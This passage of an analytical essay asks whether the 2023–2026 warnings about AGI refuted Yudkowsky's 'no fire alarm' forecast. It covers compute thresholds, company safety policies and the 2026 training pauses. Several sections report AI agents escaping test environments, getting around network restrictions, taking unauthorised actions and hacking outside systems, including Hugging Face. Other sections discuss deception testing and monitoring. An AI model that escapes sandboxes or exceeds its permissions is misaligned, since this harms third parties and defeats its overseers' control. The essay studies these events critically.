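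A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the number of operations needed to produce a certain dangerous ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 10²⁶/27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, three years later, which is less than half of the European threshold of 10²⁵. At this rate, lowering a threshold tenfold keeps it useful for only about two more years.

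Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for American rules. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that this is about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this objection by covering only large AI developers. But the objection would get stronger as chips became cheaper, because more small companies could then afford 10²⁵ operations. A threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models and still cover harmless ones.

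The disclosure also showed how little outsiders knew. McCandlish said people had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude. The commenter on backslashN's post had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a family of models that he now thinks mostly fell below 10²⁶. This kind of alarm can't warn outsiders unless developers report the amount of computation or inspectors can check it. backslashN worried about plans for international agreements that assume anyone building dangerous AI will need a cluster large enough for inspectors to find.

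One alternative is to measure what the computation achieves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This measure would account for better methods, but not for what a model learns in later training. Radar Digital cites three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. The scores came from different test settings, so small gaps mean little. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more of the later training,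 which could bring its own safety problems.

Anthropic would instead test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and estimate how much of its own research AI is doing. Outside evaluators would check this from inside the companies. These methods measure the danger more directly. But many of the tests need a trained model, which can do harm during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

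## What AI companies did

Governments left most decisions about AI to the companies that build it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, so each knew that the other two had publicly acknowledged the danger. If only doubt about one another's views had held them back, they should have started to act differently in the summer of 2023.

### The six months of the proposed pause

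The pause would have run from 22 March to 22 September 2023, counting from the date on the letter. OpenAI came closest to observing it. Altman told the Senate in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He wasn't complying with the letter, which he had criticised as short on technical detail, and OpenAI kept developing GPT-4. A company that has just finished a large model needs time to gather chips and data for the next one, so OpenAI might have waited anyway. In November, Altman told the *Financial Times* that work on GPT-5 had begun.

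On 10 May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, although the letter had asked laboratories not to train such models. Twenty days later Hassabis, whose laboratory was building Gemini, signed the extinction statement. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version of Gemini took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times its estimate for GPT-4. Anthropic was raising money for a much stronger model of its own. According to TechCrunch, it told investors that spring that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

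Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter he signed. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. The model behind Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so xAI could train it within the letter's limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI and had not signed, complained in *AI safety* that the limit seemed designed to hold OpenAI back while its competitors caught up, and that Musk's plans for a rival chatbot made this look worse.

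### Computing power, spending and releases

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its estimates rise from 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Such estimates can be far off, as Anthropic's disclosure about Claude showed, but they do not suggest that the largest training runs stopped growing after the warnings.

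Capital spending also rose. The table shows the figures, in billions of dollars, from the accounts of two companies that train their own models. The totals include offices and other equipment, but data centres account for most of the increase.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 |

The companies together spent 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2023. New models also came out faster. Anthropic released a major new version of Claude about every four months in 2023 and 2024, and about every two months in the second half of 2025. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with several other models in between.

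These figures show that the companies didn't halt, but not what they would have done without the warnings. ChatGPT's success gave every company a reason to speed up. If training computation would otherwise have grown sixfold a year after 2023 instead of fourfold, the warnings would have had a large effect, even though growth seemed to continue the old trend. The warnings could also have sped up growth, since claims that AI could be extremely powerful may attract investors. The two companies' combined spending fell by 5 percent in 2023, but the warnings may not explain the fall, because Meta had announced its cuts that February, before the pause letter.

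### Alarms agreed in advance

Aaronson did not sign the pause letter, partly because its supporters disagreed about why a pause was needed. He proposed instead that people agree on "fire alarms, red lines, whatever you want to call them", and on a response to each. Two of his earlier alarms had already gone off. Students had used chatbots to cheat, and a depressed person had died by suicide after talking to one. His new list included a hacker exploiting security flaws found with a chatbot, and a terrorist using one to help make a weapon.

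Aaronson thought such a list would also help with forecasting. If people had agreed that some behaviour was unacceptable, and the trend across earlier models suggested that the next one would be capable of it, there would be a clear case for delaying that model. One of his readers asked what he would have done if the same events had involved email or a search engine instead of the chatbot. Another recalled that people had once expected the first death caused by a self-driving car to end the technology. People who haven't committed to a response in advance can decide after the event that they accept it.

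Several AI companies soon made commitments of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of ability with levels of protection. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company had to guard it more closely against misuse and theft. A month later OpenAI announced its own framework and a team to prepare for catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such documents share, including commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

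These frameworks are close to the alarm that Grace suggested people could build. But most of the thresholds each cover one danger, such as biological weapons or hacking, and a model far from AGI could cross one. The company that wants to sell the model usually also decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

Some of the alarms have prompted action. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its third level of protection, which includes classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold for that level.

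### How well companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their commitments, using what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have good security it hasn't disclosed, but it does mean that outsiders couldn't tell whether the promise had been kept.

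The Future of Life Institute graded companies that same summer, and none got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The institute was not a neutral judge, because it had organised the pause letter.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was OpenAI's best-known safety promise after the warnings. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

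Outside testing has grown, although it began before the public warnings. Aaronson mentions that before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could deceive people. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had said he would give outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive.

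### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. It kept its existing protections but turned several of the stricter ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

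One of Anthropic's reasons for the change is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's first prediction. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped each threshold would help create agreement about the danger. When a model crossed one, the company would show the evidence to other companies and to governments and ask them to act too. But the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

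Anthropic had written these thresholds years ahead and its own staff ran the tests, but it still could not say for certain whether a model had crossed them. This strongly supports the view that the evidence will remain arguable, at least until the tests improve. Anthropic also reported that government action had been slow and was not progressing on its own as AI became more capable.

The other main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very costly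 protections or even a pause.

Anthropic's promise always included exceptions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second let it lower its protections if any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

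Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still saw a loss, because a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have moved others to act. Stopping work on a company's main product is expensive and hard to fake, unlike signing a statement. A leading company that paused would have resembled the actor at Brown University who walked out when the alarm rang.

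Anthropic also changed the threshold most relevant to AGI. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a newly hired remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic no longer promises a full safety argument when a model reaches the threshold, although it recommends that the industry require one.

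### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it did so because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because an unreleased model called Astra showed signs of reaching "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

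The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller ones continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

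This is the best example so far of a company agreeing to an alarm in advance and then obeying it. However, the threshold concerned hacking, not AGI, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the group that oversees the framework. The break-in may also have mattered more than the threshold.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who suggested that the employees' letter had brought about the pauses. But two days after the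 letter came out, Altman was already saying that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause, so the break-in is the more likely cause.

OpenAI's second pause began after an AI agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. In August, it had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they received its most serious kind of alert and could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert was of that kind, but the run continued for more than two hours after it. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an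 order.

After stopping that run, OpenAI halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the halt, it had its own AI agents look for ways out of the test environments, and they found several flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with an offline copy of the web in place of the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

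The two pauses add up to less than four weeks, while the 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to pause for six months. OpenAI decided when each would start and end. Steven Adler, a former employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

### Why a worried company may carry on

A company can believe the warnings and still keep developing AI because it expects its rivals to do so. In May 2023, eight days before the extinction statement, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because the number of developers was growing fast and the cost was falling. Axios described the companies' position in 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma.

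Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or continue. The table shows their scores for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't help, because it doesn't change the scores. The companies need something that does, such as a law with penalties.

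A company that thinks the race could kill everyone may prefer slowing down together to winning. If both companies do, the 3s and 4s in the table change places. Let *p* be the probability that B slows down. Slowing down gives A an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and continuing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should slow down if *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A fire alarm could help in this game, because it would make each company more confident that the other would slow down. Coordination gets harder with more companies. If A has five rivals and each is independently 80 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all five will is only about 33 percent.

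Competition is a different obstacle from the one Yudkowsky stressed, the fear of looking foolish. If that fear were the main problem, company heads would keep their worries private until concern became respectable, then speak and act. They spoke in May 2023, but their companies kept building. If competition is the main problem, it should lead executives to talk openly about the danger, take precautions that cost little, drop expensive ones that rivals don't match, and ask for rules that bind everyone.

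Most of what the companies did fits the second description. Anthropic kept the protections it could sustain, gave up its promise to pause, and then called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to help by changing companies' incentives.

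The pauses of 2026 fit less well, since OpenAI stopped some of its work without any agreement, even though it said this put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). Competition may still explain why the pauses were short. The break-ins also gave companies more reason to pause, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and another incident could have hurt them more than a few weeks' delay.

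Companies can also use competition as an excuse to push ahead. Coxon told Axios he had sometimes seen "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people there justify doing so. According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. A company with that belief would find it hard to trust any rival's promise to slow down.

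In its new policy, Anthropic says it would adopt stronger protections if its rivals did or if it had a clear lead. This could help show how much competition explains the company's conduct. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and still did not adopt stronger protections, fear of falling behind could not be the reason.

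## Whether the warnings refute the forecast, and what follows for abrupt takeoff

People who agree on what happened after 2023 still disagree on whether it refutes Yudkowsky's prediction. Some think the alarm rang in spring 2023, while others take the continuing argument as proof that he was right. The answer also matters for abrupt takeoff, since some people expected no alarm only because they thought AI would give the world nothing to react to until the end.

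### An inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett (2023) made an early case for refutation in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on the first day of the Bletchley summit. He argued that most stories about AI disaster rested on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which the public and governments miss the danger until it is too late, or do little about it. He thought the year's executive order, summit, Senate hearing, public statements and press coverage had shown this assumption to be false. All of these came while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly touched the economy.

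Barnett traced the assumption to a scenario Yudkowsky described in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In it, a small team working in a basement combines published research with a few insights of its own and builds an AI clever enough to rewrite itself. The rest takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Nobody regulates the project because nobody outside it has seen anything that seems to need regulating. Barnett read the 2017 essay as part of the same view. This reading goes slightly beyond the essay, which did not commit to a speed.

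Barnett also quoted a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. In it, somebody uses an AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, another AI tries to escape from its data centre, and news coverage fades within days, as it does after an oil spill. The researcher Stefan Schubert had found this implausible. He pointed out that people understand oil spills, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and stronger every year. Events in 2026 support Schubert's view. The models that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, yet OpenAI paused part of its training in response and later asked California for a stricter safety law.

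Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to watch a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal weights to make it "drunk", or check its answers with a separate AI lie detector. He didn't claim that these methods would catch everything. He expected regulators to get stricter as evidence of danger grew, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having no rules.

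Barnett's deadline is still eight years away. So far no American law requires tests of this kind, and in early December Mowshowitz (2026) was still reporting in *AI #197* on an essay in which Dario Amodei set out what legislation should include. The forecast could also come true too late to help. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, as some well-informed people now expect, a good law on deception in 2034 would make Barnett right about the law but wrong that humanity would deal with the problem in time.

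The people who replied to Barnett mostly agreed that pessimists had underrated governments. One, who signed as JWS, thought the pessimists had assumed a takeoff so fast that there would be no fire alarm and nothing governments did could matter. He said this assumption wasn't holding up well. Another, Sammy Martin, noted that Britain's new institute planned to test models for deception before anyone had caught a model deceiving people in the way safety researchers feared most. He thought governments had looked helpless only because officials did not yet understand what seemed obvious to specialists, and that once they did, they would act, though perhaps badly.

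Harrison Durland was more cautious. He asked how often such political talk leads to action, and feared that governments would delay it, water it down or turn it towards lesser risks before moving on to the next crisis. This describes the following two years better than Barnett's argument does. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Early in 2026, the introduction to a podcast interview with Nate Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, recalled the alarm of 2023, then said, "And then: we moved on." People had started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. Within months the subject was back in the headlines.

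Barnett was therefore right that people would notice. This counts heavily against the broad reading of the forecast, which implied that public discussion would hardly change. He was less accurate about what would follow, because attention faded and then returned, and most of the binding rules he expected have not yet appeared.

### What would count against the strict reading

The strict reading still holds, because respected people continue to disagree. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, found that the year's warnings had brought no "unifying realization of the risks", only battles between "deeply divided factions". Three years of much stronger evidence have not ended those battles. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), in *The Intercept*, accused the technology world of dreaming up imaginary doomsdays while ignoring a real danger of war between nuclear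 powers. The technology writer M.G. Siegler reported that the fear was going mainstream and that his own family kept messaging him about it, but his *AI's "No Fate" Future* (2026) also held that nobody knows whether AI is about to end humanity, least of all the people announcing it.

Even people who take the danger seriously disagree widely about it. In November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a chance of perhaps 20 percent that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or the surrounding chaos. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that there was still "a good chance" of managing the risks.

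The forecast's survival means little if nothing could have counted against it. Critics at Mechanize, a start-up that Barnett later co-founded, have made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's wider case for doom, in an essay reproduced in the forum post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The complaint is too strong for the 2017 forecast, because a survey could show that the strict reading is false.

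Suppose pollsters asked researchers at the leading conferences whether AGI was likely within ten years and serious precautions were already due, and what share of their colleagues would say yes. If nine in ten said yes and guessed that about nine in ten of their colleagues would too, the field would have something close to common knowledge. The pollsters should also ask whether AGI exists yet, so that nobody can later defend the forecast by claiming that AGI had already arrived by then. Such a survey is practical, since Julian Michael's team asked language researchers in 2022 for both their own views and their guesses about colleagues' views. No survey has found anywhere near this much agreement.

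Until AGI arrives, though, each year without an alarm only weakly supports Yudkowsky, because an alarm might still come. Someone in 2017 might have thought that an alarm was as likely as not to come before AGI, and that if it came, it was equally likely to come in any of the next twenty years. After nine years without one, their probability that it would never come should have risen to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 11/20), or about 65 percent, so the continuing disagreement makes the strict reading modestly more credible.

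A fairer test is whether people can act on AGI without fear of looking foolish, and on that test the evidence has moved against Yudkowsky. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He later asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, to advise his new institute. Gowers (2026), who had always worried more about climate change, wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he accepted "because I don't really know how much I ought to be worried". Tsimerman thought that lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent would be worth the effort, since it would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

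Writing under his own name on a widely read blog, Gowers gave his uncertainty as a reason to help, unlike the people Yudkowsky was arguing with in 2017, who gave theirs as a reason to wait.

By late 2026 people could safely raise the alarm among mathematicians and at AI laboratories, but less safely at a left-wing talk for a book critical of the technology industry. When the programmer alex wennerberg asked there why protesters against data centres had so little to do with activists who fear extinction, the audience laughed. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) concluded that few people outside a small community take the predictions very seriously. This is hard to reconcile with the polls, in which most Americans see at least a moderate risk to humanity. But a person can report concern privately in a poll and still laugh in a crowded room,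 which is roughly what Yudkowsky's account of embarrassment would predict.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares said later

Yudkowsky does not appear to have graded the forecast in public, but his later statements show how his expectations of other people changed and, in some respects, stayed the same. In April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. He presented this as an April Fool's joke, though few readers took it as only a joke. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the announcement's opening, which says humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

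That autumn, Soares (2022) extended the pessimism to warning shots in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, which treated COVID-19 as a practice run. In early 2021 he had advised people to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. It had few defenders, little money behind it and mostly public funding, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. If governments would not restrict it under those conditions, Soares argued, they would not restrain AI, where enormous commercial interests push the other way and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expected governments to respond sensibly to an AI incident now had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

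Several readers thought he was drawing too much from one case. They pointed out that governments had done reasonably well at handling the Y2K computer bug, securing Soviet nuclear weapons and tracking dangerous asteroids. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government can be good at a hard thing and bad at an easier one, so perhaps a 10 percent hope remained. Another reader suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down even if no policy changed.

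This last suggestion has held up best. The companies started the pauses of 2026 while Congress was still debating bills. A prediction market mentioned under the same post gave a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, which now looks much too low. Events have also changed Soares's own example. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, pending new rules. So a government did eventually respond to the warning shot, but more than five years after the pandemic began. It is unclear whether governments would have that long to respond to AI.

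The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave a reason warning shots might fail that fits the 2017 essay more closely. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had threatened some of its users. In a comment that a reader quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so people can disagree about whether the event was a warning or a minor bug. The break-ins of 2026 were harder to dismiss, though some observers still played them down. Soares made a similar concession about milder cases on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that when an AI tries to escape in a laboratory, "maybe that's worrying, maybe it's not".

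By then he and Yudkowsky were putting most of their effort into public persuasion. MIRI had made communication its priority in 2024, and in September 2025 the two men published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In an interview for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky said that people have long been reluctant to seem alarmist, and that someone had to speak plainly and find out how the world would react. He had blamed the same reluctance in 2017. But since he was now writing for the general public, he had evidently come to think there was some chance of changing opinion before the end.

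A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio had all praised the book and that a congressman had held it up in the chamber. They also reported that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed some of this only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it had been much worse than the first announcement implied. For about two months, the public knew nothing of events that later alarmed it, which is a small instance of the secrecy the essay had warned about.

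### Did the forecast help to defeat itself?

A prediction can fail because people believed it. If an economist warns of a run on the banks and the government guarantees deposits in response, there may be no run. Yudkowsky told his readers that no alarm would come and that they should act anyway. Some of them, or people who thought like them, later organised public warnings, and the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to create common knowledge.

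Barnett thought organised effort had mattered little, because the timing of events suggested that impressive language models had prompted most of them. Ulrik Horn replied that some of the movement on policy might be due to years of funding and work by effective altruists. He cited a ranking of think tanks on AI that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House. Siebe Rozendal warned against relying on the ranking, since some rather obscure institutes had also done well in it. But he agreed with Horn's general point, arguing that the groundwork had given the worry credibility, which made it easier for people like Bengio and Hinton to read the arguments and be open about their concerns.

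Both explanations can be true. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how they might fit together. Its writer had spent years working out what various advances in AI would mean and how much time regulation would need, setting up the ideas like dominoes, and ChatGPT knocked over the first one. The post argues that ChatGPT was a warning shot, but that "most of the action happened beforehand in my head". Someone who hadn't done that thinking saw a clever chatbot.

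If that is typical, preparation helped turn an ambiguous event into a warning, but there is little reason to give the essay much credit. The Future of Life Institute held its conference on AI risk nine months before the essay came out, and Bostrom's book was already three years old. Hinton gave technical reasons for changing his mind. No one has shown that the organisers of either statement would have stayed quiet without the essay.

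Self-defeat could explain only a failure of the broad reading, because the strict reading hasn't failed. If readers of the essay did help to change public opinion years before AGI, the broad forecast was still wrong, although Yudkowsky would presumably have been glad to be wrong in that way.

### Two people who stopped waiting

In the summer of 2026 an anonymous software engineer announced in a forum post, *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, that it was time to act. The engineer had first considered doing so more than three years earlier. Since then, an employer had told the engineer to stop writing code by hand, a company had partly withheld a model because it was dangerous, and another model had broken out of its test environment. The engineer also cited a solved mathematics problem and a football tournament in which robots, for the first time, looked able to play with toddlers.

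The writer's response was modest. They planned to quadruple some small donations, spend spare time on advocacy and perhaps start a local campaign group, while keeping their job and leaving most of their savings alone. They posted publicly because they doubted there would ever be a good "Schelling point" for pulling the alarm, a moment that stands out so clearly that people choose it without consulting one another. Announcing the decision might get others to consider it too, and somebody might say so if it was too early.

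This is Granovetter's crowd from a participant's point of view, with one person acting in the hope of lowering the threshold for the next. It also supports Yudkowsky's remark that anyone who named an alarm would name a different one, since few researchers are waiting for toddler-level football as their signal. One participant in the discussion under the post wasn't afraid of looking foolish but hesitated because they felt too ordinary to be of any use, a reason the 2017 essay hardly considers.

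Geoffrey Irving also stopped waiting, but from a very different position. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and then been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, so he had seen evidence that few outsiders see. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in *TIME*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He didn't claim the figure was precise. It reflected several basic disputes about AI, which he did not expect anyone to settle "until it's too late to change course", and he wanted a pause now.

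The engineer had a list of triggers and acted when enough of them had gone off. Irving denied that any such list would settle the matter, which put him closer to the 2017 essay than almost anyone else who has held an official post. His article is good evidence for the strict reading, because the disputes still looked unresolved to the former chief scientist of a government testing institute, so better access to the models has not ended them. But the article appeared in a mass-market magazine, which is evidence against the broad reading.

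Irving also had a different idea of who needs to hear an alarm. In an August interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he said that fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown if they agreed to one: the heads of the laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. A group that small doesn't need an alarm that reaches the whole world. In his experience, though, the laboratory heads wanted to hear only about steps they would not have to take alone.

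Both he and the engineer made clear what they wanted. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Jacob Coxon's warning, the most widely read of the year, did not say what anybody was supposed to do.

### What an early alarm says about takeoff

Fast takeoff is only one reason to expect no alarm. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, has long been the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, which he described in 2018 as a world in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Yet in 2022 he wrote that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that a strong consensus about this was unlikely before such systems posed a meaningful annual risk to humanity. He wrote that there was "not necessarily any" fire alarm. He also saw a good chance that the world would respond unproductively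 even with a consensus.

Christiano thought the obstacle was disagreement, which can persist however many advances people see. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that catastrophe was "credible and plausible enough" to prepare for, whether they put it at 5, 50 or 90 percent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in an interview the same month he described an AI takeover as possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The post also devotes a section to the many sceptics. So the strict forecast can hold even if takeoff is gradual, and refuting the forecast would not by itself refute an abrupt takeoff.

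The weaker kind of alarm that did occur, with many experts and much of the public openly worried while AGI did not yet exist, might still be evidence about speed. Suppose somebody gave abrupt takeoff a 50 percent chance, and thought a wide early alarm had a probability of 0.3 if takeoff was going to be abrupt and 0.7 if it was going to be gradual. By Bayes' rule, the alarm should change the first figure to

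0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30.

The credence in abrupt takeoff falls from 50 to 30 percent. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the probability of the alarm if takeoff is abrupt and its probability if takeoff is not. If the two are equal, even a loud alarm leaves the credence at 50 percent.

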